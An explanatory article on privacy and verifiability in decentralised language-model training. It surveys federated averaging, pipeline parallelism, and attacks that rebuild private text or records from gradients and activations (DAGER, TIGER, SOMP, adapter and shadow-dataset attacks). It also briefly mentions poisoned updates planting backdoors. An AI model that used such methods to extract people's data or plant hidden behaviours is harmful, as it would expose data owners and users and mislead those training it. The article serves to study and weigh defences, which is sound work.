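# Privacy of model weights and training data in decentralised machine learning, and its trade-off with verifiability

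## Who holds the data and the weights when many parties train or run a model

Decentralised machine learning means training or running a model on computers that belong to several parties, who need not know or trust one another. Hospitals do it when they want a joint diagnostic model but are not allowed to pool their patients' records. Start-ups and hobbyists do it when none of them owns enough hardware to train a large model alone. Google introduced the best-known form, federated learning, in 2016. Since about 2024, several companies have used related methods to train language models over ordinary internet connections.

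Both the training data and the model's weights may be worth keeping secret in such a system. The weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has all of them can run the model and change it. The participants also have reasons to check on one another. A client may send a corrupted contribution, a volunteer may claim payment for work it never did, and an organiser may release a different model from the one the participants trained. Checking usually requires seeing information that privacy would keep hidden, so the two aims conflict. How much they conflict depends on who holds the data and the weights to begin with.

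### One training step

A language model in training learns to predict the next word in a text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with its own weights and passes the result, called an activation, to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. If the model gave the true next token probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows as *p* falls.

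All of that is the forward pass. In the backward pass the computer works from the last layer to the first and calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these numbers is the gradient. Moving every weight a small step against the gradient lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, *L* for the loss on the current examples and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Practical optimisers follow the same principle but also use earlier gradients to adjust the step. A large run repeats this step tens of thousands of times on new batches of text.

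After such work, a participant sends others an update, which may be the gradient or the total change in the weights after several steps. Either way, the update depends on the particular examples that produced it, so sending updates instead of data does not by itself keep the data private.

### Federated averaging

Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2026 review of verifiable federated learning, break a round of training into four moves. Every client (a participant with its own dataset) trains the current model on its own data. It sends the resulting weights to a server, the aggregator. The server combines what it receives into one global model, then sends that model back to the clients, and the next round starts. The standard way to combine is federated averaging:

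$$\theta_{t} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\; \theta_{i,t}$$

In this formula θ<sub>i,t</sub> is the set of weights that client *i* has after local training in round *t*, |D<sub>i</sub>| is the number of examples the client holds, and |D| is the total over all *n* clients. Suppose there are two clients, a hospital with 3,000 records and another with 1,000, and after local training a certain weight is 0.40 at the first and 0.80 at the second. The new global value is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50.

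Clients often save bandwidth by sending only the difference between their weights and those of the previous global model. The server then adds the weighted average of these differences to the old weights. It needs only that average, not any single client's difference.

Language-model runs over the internet use almost the same arithmetic. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which each participant *r* takes 30 ordinary training steps from the shared weights and computes the difference Δ<sub>r</sub> between where it started and where it ended. All participants then apply

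$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha \, \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

where *R* is the number of participants, α is a second step size, and the hat marks compression. Each participant sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits, and carries the remainder over to later rounds, which shrinks the traffic more than 146 times. With α = 1, the setting for most of the run, and with compression left aside, the right-hand side is simply the average of the participants' weights. That is federated averaging with equal shares.

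A hospital in a federated project trains on records that nobody else may see, whereas participants in Covenant-72B trained on public web text that the organisers had prepared and assigned to them. The run is good evidence that this kind of averaging works at scale, but it provides no evidence about protecting private data because it used none.

### The arrangements in use

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two terms that policy writing often confuses. Distributed training uses data centres in different places under one coordinating organisation, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Decentralised training uses computers contributed by a community, with no central coordinator. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model from the company Prime Intellect, though it hardly qualifies on a strict reading because only approved participants could join. They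 concede that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised, and that two central elements tend to remain: a single server that synchronises the copies of the model, and an organisation that assigns work and monitors the machines. In practice, "decentralised" is also used for runs that keep a little central control.

Decentralised federated learning, as *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) uses the term, has no averaging server. Devices still train locally but combine one another's models directly. This peer-to-peer design removes the one party that saw every update, but it sends updates to other participants, who may be strangers, so it is not automatically more private.

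Federated learning and most peer-to-peer training are forms of data parallelism, in which each participant holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. In Covenant-72B's training, participants uploaded compressed updates to online storage that all the others could read. A validator scored the updates and chose which to include, and each participant then downloaded the chosen updates and averaged them locally. Every participant had to have the weights in order to train the model, and the developers published them anyway. Holding a full copy also takes a lot of memory, and a Covenant participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. In *Orion-100B*, a 2026 report from the rival developer Macrocosmos, Cruz puts the price of that at about $50 an hour and remarks that almost no one can join on such terms.

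Pipeline parallelism splits the model instead, and each participant holds one stage, a few consecutive layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked in Pluralis-8B, a training run by the company Pluralis Research with seven stages and many machines on each. A coordinating process, the "trainer", holds a share of the text and no weights. It sends a piece of text to a machine in the first stage, gets activations back, forwards them to a machine in the second stage, and so on until the last stage computes the loss. It then goes through the same machines in reverse order, sending each the gradient of the loss with respect to that stage's output. Each machine computes the gradient for its own weights and keeps it. Machines on the same stage process different text, so their weights drift apart, and every 20 steps they average 5% of those weights.

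In the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, the operator, Pluralis, could have put the whole model together at any time. It ran every machine in the first and last stages and four in each middle stage, did all the averaging on its own machines, and saved checkpoints. The paper's claim that no single party ever possesses the full weights holds for the outside contributors, who could join only the five middle stages, but not for Pluralis. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

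Running a finished model (inference) takes only forward passes, so there are no gradients or updates. If one stranger's machine serves the whole model, its owner can read the user's prompt, the answer and the weights. If several machines serve it as a pipeline, each has only its own stage, but the first machine receives the prompt and the last produces the answer. Some training also depends on inference. In INTELLECT-2, a later Prime Intellect project, more than 800 machines generated attempts at problems for the model to learn from, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Such machines can use weights a few steps out of date, but not much older, so they need new weights throughout the run.

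The table sets out who can see what when nobody has added any protection.

| Arrangement | Data or prompts | Updates | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning with a server | Each client sees its own | The server sees every client's | Stay with the client | The server and every client hold all |
| Peer-to-peer training | Each participant sees its own | Other participants see them | Stay with the participant | Every participant holds all |
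| Data parallelism in an open run (Covenant-72B) | Public text, which the organisers assign | All participants and the validator | Stay with the participant | Every participant holds all |
| Pipeline parallelism (Pluralis-8B) | The trainer process and the first stage; the last stage sees the tokens to predict | Gradients stay on each machine; the operator's machines receive weights for averaging | The trainer process sees those at every boundary, a machine only its own stage's | One stage per contributor; the operator has every stage |
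| Serving on one stranger's machine | The host sees prompt and answer | None | The host | The host holds all |
| Serving on a chain of machines | The first host sees the prompt, the last the answer | None | Each host sees what enters and leaves its stage | One stage per host |

Data parallelism can keep data with its owners but shares the weights with contributors. Pipeline parallelism can withhold the weights from contributors, but it sends activations, which are computed from the data, across the network.

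### Adversaries

Researchers usually sort participants who might misuse what they see into a few standard types. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. The usual case is a server that averages clients' updates correctly but secretly keeps a copy of each one. A malicious party, also called Byzantine, may send anything. Malicious clients can submit poisoned updates, either to stop the model from improving or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. A malicious server can leave out some clients' updates or show different results to different people.

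In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many participants or returns repeatedly under new identities. This undermines any protection that depends on counting participants, such as a rule that no participant may hold more than one stage. Even organisers struggle to count participants. Lidin and colleagues found at least 70 distinct participant IDs over the Covenant-72B run and call this a lower bound on the number of participants, since an ID can change hands. But one operator with several IDs would inflate the count. Hardware requirements offer some defence, as long as each identity has to do real work. At the price Cruz gives, ten false Covenant participants would cost about $500 an hour. The Pluralis-8B run admitted machines with a single consumer graphics card, which let many more people take part but also makes false identities cheaper.

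### What there is to verify

Work on verification often uses commitments. A commitment is a short published value that binds its maker to some data without revealing them. If the maker later discloses the data, anyone can check that they match the commitment.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A client could use one to show that its update stays within a size limit while keeping the update private.

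An attestation is a signed statement of which code is running inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a processor that is meant to be unreadable even by the machine's owner. It lets someone who trusts the hardware confirm remotely that another party's computer is running the agreed program.

Verifiability is the ability of a named party, the verifier, to check a stated claim about how somebody trained, ran or built a model against evidence. In the scheme of Rizzini and colleagues, the claim is a statement about the public record of a run, such as "this update came from applying the declared training rule to the previous checkpoint". The party making the claim produces the evidence using private information that the verifier lacks. The verifier then runs an agreed test on the statement and the evidence, and accepts or rejects the claim. The evidence must also be tied to a particular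 round, or a client could reuse a proof from an earlier one.

Calling a scheme "verifiable" means little without saying who can verify it. Several older schemes, including VerifyNet, let clients check the server's addition, but the check relies on secret values that a trusted authority gives to the participants at the start. A regulator who never received those values cannot check the addition, even with a complete record of the run.

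The claims that recur are these:

- Honest contribution: a participant's update obeys the rules of the run and does not sabotage the model.
- Correct computation: an update, or an answer to a prompt, is what the declared procedure gives when applied to the declared weights.
- Correct aggregation: the server combined exactly the updates it should have, in the declared way, and showed everyone the same result.
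- Data used: the training drew on a particular dataset, or left certain records out.
- Privacy applied: the participant or server really did add the noise, or impose the limits, that it promised.
- Identity of the model: the model that answers users, or that a company releases, is the one that came out of the training or that an auditor examined.
- Behaviour of the model: the model performs as its makers say, for instance on a test of accuracy or safety.

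The first five roughly match the claims in Rizzini and colleagues' taxonomy, which covers only training and aggregation. The last two matter more once the model is finished.

Proving one claim rarely proves another. Proof that a client ran the right training procedure is of little use if nobody has established which data it used. Proof that an update lies within a permitted range is weaker still, because a client can make up numbers in that range without training anything. A server can also aggregate poisoned updates correctly. Good behaviour in tests does not show that a model was trained honestly either. Rizzini and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an untrusted trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. Of the 13 existing systems they reviewed, ten address the correctness of aggregation, six address local training, and only two tie an update to a registered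 dataset.

### How large these runs are

Decentralised training has produced working language models, though they are small by the standards of the leading companies. The table gives computing effort in FLOP, or elementary arithmetic operations. The figures for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B are estimates based on the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who took part |
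|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved nodes |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware; about 17 participants per round |
| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | Anyone with the hardware; 330 contributor nodes in all, about 60 at a time |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | about 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 rented chips, no outsiders |
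| Grok 4 (2025) | – | – | about 5 × 10²⁶ | One company, xAI |

Covenant-72B is the strongest result so far for open participation. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 32.7% for INTELLECT-1. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it scored 80.6%, against 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. Synchronising took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing, compared with about 8 minutes in every 46 for INTELLECT-1. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and according to the newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026), Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks a bit old-fashioned now.

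Pluralis-8B ran for 40 days on mostly consumer graphics cards. For each unit of computing power in the pool, it processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster training a model of similar size. That is respectable given that machines kept joining and leaving (669 arrivals and 607 departures), although Pluralis owned all of the first and last stages, which supplied about 30% of the pooled power. The training loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre. The reference run used the same compression methods, however, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm but not how much the compression affected the loss. Orion-100B has the most parameters of the four, but it was a test of the training system and stopped after two days, having processed about a thousandth as many tokens as Covenant-72B.

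In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. This is almost exactly the ratio for Covenant-72B, which was still in training then, while Pluralis-8B used about 16,000 times less compute than Grok 4. The true gap is probably wider by now. In a more recent overview, Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, released in mid-2025, as the largest known run, but it also estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year.

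Decentralised runs had been growing faster, at about 20 times a year since 2020. If both trends held, they would meet in roughly five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen within the decade, mainly because volunteers and small firms are unlikely to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days, close to GPT-4's scale but far short of Grok 4's. The runs of 2026 so far support that doubt. The largest decentralised runs in Epoch AI's 2025 count used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Another year of twentyfold growth would have produced a run of around 10²⁵ FLOP, but Covenant-72B did not exceed even the largest runs of 2025.

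## Recovering training data from the gradients and activations that machines exchange

An update depends on the examples that produced it, so an attacker can sometimes reconstruct those examples from the update, which is called gradient inversion. The usual attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which knows the current model and receives each client's update. A client gains no privacy by sending its new weights instead of a gradient. After one plain training step, the server can recover the gradient by subtracting the new weights from the old ones and dividing by the learning rate.

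### Reading a record off the gradient

A linear layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W* and adds a list of numbers *b*, called the bias, so its output is *y* = *Wx* + *b*. In the backward pass the computer works out how much the loss would change if each output rose slightly. Call these numbers *g*, the output gradient. A single weight W<sub>ij</sub> affects the loss only by multiplying the input x<sub>j</sub> on its way to the output y<sub>i</sub>, and the bias b<sub>i</sub> goes straight into y<sub>i</sub>. For one example, then,

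$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i\, x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = g_i$$

Every row of the weight gradient is the whole input multiplied by one number, and the bias gradient contains that same number.

If the input is (2, −1, 3) and the output gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the first row of the weight gradient is 0.5 × (2, −1, 3) = (1, −0.5, 1.5) and the second is −0.2 × (2, −1, 3) = (−0.4, 0.2, −0.6). The bias gradient is (0.5, −0.2), and dividing either row by the matching entry of the bias gradient returns the input. If this is the first layer of the network, the input is the record itself, perhaps three standardised measurements from a patient. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same algebra for the common case in which the layer is followed by ReLU, a function that replaces negative outputs with zero. An output set to zero passes no gradient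 back, so the server needs at least one output that is positive for that example.

Clients normally average the gradient over a batch of examples, and the division then returns a mixture. Suppose the client adds a second record, (0, 4, 1), whose first output gradient is 1.5. The averaged first row is (0.5, 2.75, 1.5) and the averaged first bias gradient is 1. Their ratio is a quarter of the first record plus three quarters of the second, and it matches neither. In general the server gets

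$$\sum_{j=1}^{B} \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{g_{i,j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B} g_{i,k}}$$

where *B* is the number of examples, g<sub>i,j</sub> is the gradient of output *i* for example *j*, and the server does not know the shares α.

An attacker can sometimes separate the records mixed together in a batch's gradient. Every row of the weight gradient combines the same few records in different proportions, so with two records all the rows lie in one plane, however many rows there are. According to Diana and colleagues, researchers have used this fact, together with the zeros that ReLU produces, to separate batches of up to 200 records exactly. These attacks need fewer records in the batch than numbers in each record, which is usually true of images but not of patient tables with few columns.

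### Gradient matching

In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues proposed a more general method, which Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe as still the core of most attacks. The attacker makes up an input, computes the gradient that it would have produced, and compares this with the gradient the client sent. It then adjusts the made-up input to bring the two closer:

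$$\arg\min_{x,\,y}\; d\big(\nabla L(x, y),\; \nabla L(x^*, y^*)\big)$$

Here x* and y* are the client's real example and its label, and *d* is a measure of distance. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The first demonstrations used small, shallow networks. Later versions compared the directions of the gradients and penalised speckled images, which steered the search towards natural-looking ones. One attack takes roughly 10,000 iterations.

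Gradient matching is harder for text than for images, because an attacker can adjust pixel values gradually but must choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The 2022 attack LAMP alternated between adjusting the numbers that represent the text and rearranging whole words with a language model's help. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, tested LAMP on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using film reviews as the private text. On ROUGE-1, which measures from 0 to 100 how many individual words two texts share regardless of order, LAMP scored 32 for a single review and about 1 for a batch of eight. Given results like these, a client training a language model on ordinary batches might have felt fairly safe.

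### Testing tokens against the gradient

A better attack on language models goes back to the plane in which all the mixtures lie. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, contain attention layers, in which the model relates the tokens of a text to one another. Each attention layer first multiplies every token's list of numbers by several weight matrices, one of which produces "queries". Stack the lists for all *T* tokens in a batch as the rows of a matrix *Z*, each with *d* numbers. The queries are *Q* = *ZW<sub>Q</sub>*, and the gradient for the query weights is

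$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

Each column of this gradient is a combination of the *T* token lists, so if *T* is smaller than *d*, the columns cannot span the whole *d*-dimensional space. They span the same subspace as the token lists if ∂L/∂Q has full rank, which is a mild condition. The attacker can find this subspace without a bias term or labels.

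DAGER (Petrov et al., 2024) uses the subspace to test which tokens were in the batch. For each token in the vocabulary, the attacker computes the list of numbers it would have fed into the layer and measures how far that list lies from the subspace. If the token was in the batch, its list lies in the subspace, apart from rounding errors. Any other token's list would lie there only by coincidence, because a few dozen lists span at most a few dozen of the space's thousands of dimensions. In the next layer, each token's list also depends on the tokens before it, so the attacker can test whole sequences there and recover the word order.

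DAGER makes a yes-or-no decision against a strict threshold, so a slight disturbance of the gradient moves the true tokens outside the threshold and the attacker finds nothing. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) removes the threshold. It starts from a random guess at the list of numbers that represents a token, runs the guess through the model's first 15 layers, and adds up its distances from the subspaces that the gradient reveals at those layers. It then adjusts the guess to reduce the total, and replaces it with the nearest real token only at the end. It makes 500 starting guesses per token and adjusts each one up to 3,000 times. In a decoder, the kind of model that generates text, a token's activations do not depend on later tokens, so the attacker can recover a text from left to right.

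Kalikman and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with four billion parameters, using 16-token passages from Wikipedia. They added random noise to every element of the gradient before the attacker saw it. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

| Passages in the batch | DAGER, no noise | TIGER, no noise | TIGER, σ = 0.00001 | TIGER, σ = 0.0001 | TIGER, σ = 0.001 |
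|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored zero at every nonzero noise level. The headline result, a score above 70 with noise of 0.001, holds only for a single 16-token passage. With eight passages the score is 19, which may mean the attacker recovered little more than some common words. On an encoder (a model that reads a whole text at once and does not generate text), LAMP scored about 23 with batches of sixteen passages, even though it recovered almost nothing useful. TIGER's score there fell from 60 to 22 with the smallest amount of noise.

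Rounding gives a more practical comparison than added noise, since many systems store gradients in 16 bits to save space. Rounding to 16 bits reduced DAGER's score to zero, but TIGER lost less than five points on batches of four passages, so DAGER's failure did not show that rounded gradients were safe.

### What small noise guarantees

Noise of 0.001 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Differential privacy, the formal standard, requires a cap on how far any one example can move the gradient, and Kalikman and colleagues added noise without imposing one. Even if the client had scaled its gradient down to a length of at most 1, the usual analysis of Gaussian noise would give an epsilon of around 500,000 for a single training step. A meaningful guarantee has an epsilon in single digits or not far above. Kalikman and colleagues describe settings they attacked successfully as "DP-defended",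 which overstates the defence. Their results show that noise too weak to guarantee privacy does not reliably protect it in practice either.

When Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma under noise, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed until σ passed 0.01, but they ran the attack only up to σ = 0.001. Raising σ to 0.01 might stop the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, although it would not give a formal privacy guarantee.

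Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, examine the trade-off between protection and accuracy mathematically. In their analysis, ordinary noise keeps a reconstructed input far from the real one only when the noise is large, and large noise leaves a lasting gap between the model's loss and the lowest loss it could have reached. They propose adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so that the step still points partly downhill. They report a better balance between protection and accuracy on photographs and chest X-rays. Their safety condition concerns the distance between the reconstructed input and the original, a much narrower guarantee than differential privacy, and they did not test the method against attacks on text.

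### Larger batches and smaller updates

The subspace test rules out fewer tokens as the batch grows. Once the batch contains as many tokens as the lists have dimensions, the gradient can fill the whole space, and every token in the vocabulary passes. Li and Li's attack, SOMP, tries to overcome this limit by treating the gradient as a sum of contributions from a small number of texts. The attacker first uses the separate "heads" of an attention layer, which are parallel units with their own weights, to shortlist tokens. It assembles these into candidate sentences, preferring ones that fit the gradient and read fluently. It then computes the gradient each candidate would have produced, picks the candidate whose gradient best matches the client's, subtracts that candidate's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder.

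For batches of eight film reviews on GPT-J, SOMP reached a ROUGE-1 score of 88, against 69 for DAGER. For batches of sixteen, it scored 76 against 32 on a stricter measure. Li and Li label this measure ROUGE-L, but most of their figures for smaller batches match what their appendix lists as ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. SOMP still recovered some text from batches of 128. On the much smaller GPT-2, a batch of sixteen took between 11 and 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card, so computing time is no great obstacle. SOMP tolerates noise less well than TIGER, scoring 27 on ROUGE-1 for a single text with noise of 0.0001.

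Li and Li also tested federated averaging with several rounds of local training. On GPT-2, with short snippets from reviews, the attacker still scored about 95 after clients had gone through their data ten times, although this much local training might be expected to blur the examples. Recovery was best at the lowest learning rate, which makes sense because weights that hardly move during local training produce a total update very close to a single gradient over all the data.

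Many federated projects with language models freeze the original model and train only small inserted modules called adapters, which saves bandwidth. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that sending only adapter updates can be less safe than sending full updates, even though they contain far fewer numbers. The adapters they studied pass each token's list of numbers through a narrow linear layer with a bias and a ReLU, which allows division to work. The attacker divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient for every output to get a set of mixtures of the tokens' lists. It tests every word in the vocabulary against the space those mixtures span, then builds sentences from the words that pass and checks them against an adapter deeper in the model.

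On Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, this attack recovered batches of 128 sentences almost perfectly on three standard datasets. On GPT2-Large it worked just as well for batches of up to 32 sentences, but scored zero on two of the datasets at 64 sentences or more. The abrupt failure fits Chen and colleagues' theorem that the attacker can identify at most as many distinct tokens as the adapter's narrow layer has outputs. A client can therefore gain some protection by using narrower adapters. The attack also requires an adapter placed directly after the layer that turns tokens into numbers. Chen and colleagues say that it would not apply directly to other forms of lightweight training, such as the popular method LoRA.

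Discarding most of the update gave only limited protection. When clients sent only the largest 10% of values, the attack still succeeded about 65% of the time, and with the largest 1% it succeeded about 25% of the time. The compression in Covenant-72B sent about 1.6% of values per round. The models and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but this kind of compression is meant to save bandwidth and cannot be relied on to hide private text. Adding noise stopped Chen and colleagues' attack, but they reported that this much noise left the model unusable. In their set-up, the server added the noise after combining the updates. This would protect clients from outsiders but not from the server, which had already received the updates without noise.

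### Servers that alter the model

All these attackers follow the protocol. A malicious server can attack more effectively by choosing weights that make the clients' gradients easier to separate. Diana and colleagues give many outputs of the first layer the same weights and different biases, so that each output becomes positive above a different threshold. Comparing neighbouring outputs isolates the records that fall between two thresholds. The attacker can use an algebraic test to detect when exactly one record lies there, and then recover it exactly by division. This certainty is valuable for tables of numbers, such as patient data, because errors there are harder to see than in a reconstructed face.

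Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, judge attacks of this kind effective but impractical, because clients can easily detect a tampered model. But clients can detect tampering only if they check the model, and Diana and colleagues assume that they load whatever the server sends. Their attack changes the model's weights but not its structure. In this case, verifying the model that the server distributes protects the clients' data as well as the integrity of the training.

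### The case that images are safe

Valadi and colleagues argue that researchers have overstated the danger for images. They gave the attacker nearly every advantage, which in most tests meant a batch of one image, the correct label, a single training step, and a target chosen because it looked vulnerable. They attacked five modern image classifiers at their normal resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture only from Swin-T, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result almost entirely to noise. It recovered faint traces of colour from Swin-T's successor, SwinV2-T, and from ConvNeXt-T, and practically nothing from the other two. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when the clients trained normally.

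An attack can fail because the gradient lacks the information or because the search doesn't find it. To tell these apart, Valadi and colleagues took points along a straight line from random noise to the true image and tested whether a step towards the true image improved the gradient match more than each of ten random steps of the same length. For the three detectors, at least one random step did better between 88% and 97% of the time, so an attacker starting from noise would have had nothing to guide the search. Two classifiers adapted for small images passed this test but still resisted the attack. When the attack started from the true image mixed with random noise, the result got steadily worse as the share of noise rose, which suggests that many different images fit the gradient about equally well.

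Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that gradient matching is the most realistic attack, because it assumes so little, but that it performs poorly. They prove that an upper bound on the error grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies the number of pixels by 49 and this bound by 7. The proof assumes that the attacker's search problem is bowl-shaped, which it is not in real networks, and the error itself need not rise with the upper bound. Their experiments nevertheless suggest that it does. They also found that several steps of local training made images harder to recover, whereas Li and Li found that text could still be recovered after such training.

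Five of the seven researchers behind the Valadi paper work at Scaleout Systems, a company that develops federated-learning software, so they have an interest in a reassuring result. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They tested each setting on one target image and excluded attackers with prior knowledge of what the images should look like, although an earlier attack called GradViT had used such knowledge to rebuild 224 × 224 images. They also found that small design details determine whether an attack succeeds. ResNet-18, an older network, leaked or resisted attack depending on the order of operations inside its blocks. The most troubling limitation is that common medical-imaging set-ups in hospitals use small networks and low resolution, and so resemble the configurations that leaked.

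Regulators have already had to make decisions based on evidence of this quality. In a Swedish pilot project, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded in 2023 that the weights each provider sent might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues think a useful project was lost to a poorly understood risk. But the project used tables of patient data, so their own results on images do not show that the authority was wrong. Diana and colleagues' exact recovery of tabular records gives some support to the authority's caution, though it needs a malicious server. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that someone assesses the specific risks.

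### Why text leaks more than images

The results for text and images seem to contradict each other because the attacker has to find different things. Each token comes from a finite list, and the attacker can check each one almost separately. Sixteen tokens from Gemma's vocabulary of about 260,000 amount to fewer than 300 yes-or-no choices. A colour image at 224 × 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and no list of possible values exists for a patch of it.

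That difference matters more than the type of network. A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 also has attention layers, and its gradient also spans a thin subspace, because it cuts an image into 196 patches, far fewer than the 768 numbers it uses to describe each one. An attacker can test which of 260,000 known lists lie in the subspace when the data is text, but infinitely many possible image patches would lie there, so the subspace alone does not show which ones the client used.

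The two groups of researchers also tested different attacks. Valadi and colleagues evaluated gradient matching, which also works badly on text, as LAMP's scores show. The large improvements on text came from algebraic attacks. The reassuring conclusion about images is therefore a poor guide for a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on clinical notes, because it is likely to use small batches of short texts. DAGER, TIGER and SOMP work best under those conditions. Large-scale pre-training is harder to attack, because a single batch usually contains far more tokens than the model has dimensions.

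An attacker who cannot reconstruct a record may still be able to tell whether a known record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Most of these attacks need a single client's update. Secure aggregation would hide individual updates, although some attacks get around it, but this would also prevent a validator from checking them one by one. In Covenant-72B, the validator had to see each update separately to keep out bad ones, and the other participants could see them too. This did no harm because the training text was public. If the text had been private, the validator and all the other participants would have had the information needed for a gradient-inversion attack.

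### Activations in pipeline training

In pipeline parallelism, each machine does not share the gradient for its own weights, so a curious participant cannot use the attacks above on another stage. The participant does receive activations, which depend on the text even more directly than gradients do. Each token of every example has its own set of activations, and these sets are not averaged together.

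*Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) showed how to turn activations back into text. The victim fine-tunes a publicly available model on private data, with its layers split across six stages. The attacker runs the third stage correctly but keeps a copy of the activations it receives, then recovers the text from them in two steps.

The attacker first builds a "shadow" dataset. They download the public version of the model, feed Wikipedia text through the layers before their own stage, and record the text with the activations it produces. This works because fine-tuning changes the early layers very little. For the same text, the activations in those layers before and after fine-tuning pointed in almost the same direction.

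Next, the attacker trains a second model on these pairs to predict the text from the activations. Dai and colleagues built this model from 12 layers of the same design as the victim model's layers. The trained model then takes the activations that the attacker has recorded and outputs the private text.

The tests covered GPT2-XL, Bloom-7B1 and LLaMA3-8B, which have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. On ordinary text, the reconstructions shared about 90% or more of their words with the originals. A more telling test used invented personal details and counted only exact matches of letters and digits. The attacker recovered 62% of email addresses and 42% of phone numbers from Bloom-7B1's activations, and 42% and 16% from LLaMA3-8B's. The attack also recovered at least 95% of birthdays, but at most 22% of long random strings such as Bitcoin addresses. Prompting the fine-tuned models for the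 same details revealed much less, with at most 18% of the email addresses and hardly any phone numbers.

The invented records followed a few sentence patterns ("You can reach them via email at…"), which may have made the surrounding text easier to recover than text in messy real documents. The attack also depends on the design of the attack model. When Dai and colleagues used layers from a different model family, the attack failed almost completely on the two larger victim models. This dependence offers little protection, because a participant can see the design of its own stage. When the attacker held a later stage, the recovered text was less fluent but still partly readable.

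Outside contributors to Pluralis-8B were confined to the middle stages and never received the text directly, but the attacker in Dai and colleagues' experiments also occupies a middle stage. Training the model from scratch would have hindered such an attack, because no public copy of the earlier layers existed from which to build a shadow dataset, and those layers kept changing. Someone who fine-tunes a well-known open model on strangers' machines has neither of these protections.

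### Prompts on strangers' machines

When strangers serve a finished model as a chain, the activations that pass between them come from users' prompts. The first host needs no attack, because it receives the prompt itself. A later host is in a better position than an attacker during training, because the weights no longer change. Dai and colleagues point out that earlier work on recovering text from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) assumed a finished, static model that the attacker could query. That assumption holds when strangers serve a model, though not when they train one. One of the earlier studies, from 2020, recovered between 50% and 70% of the input words.

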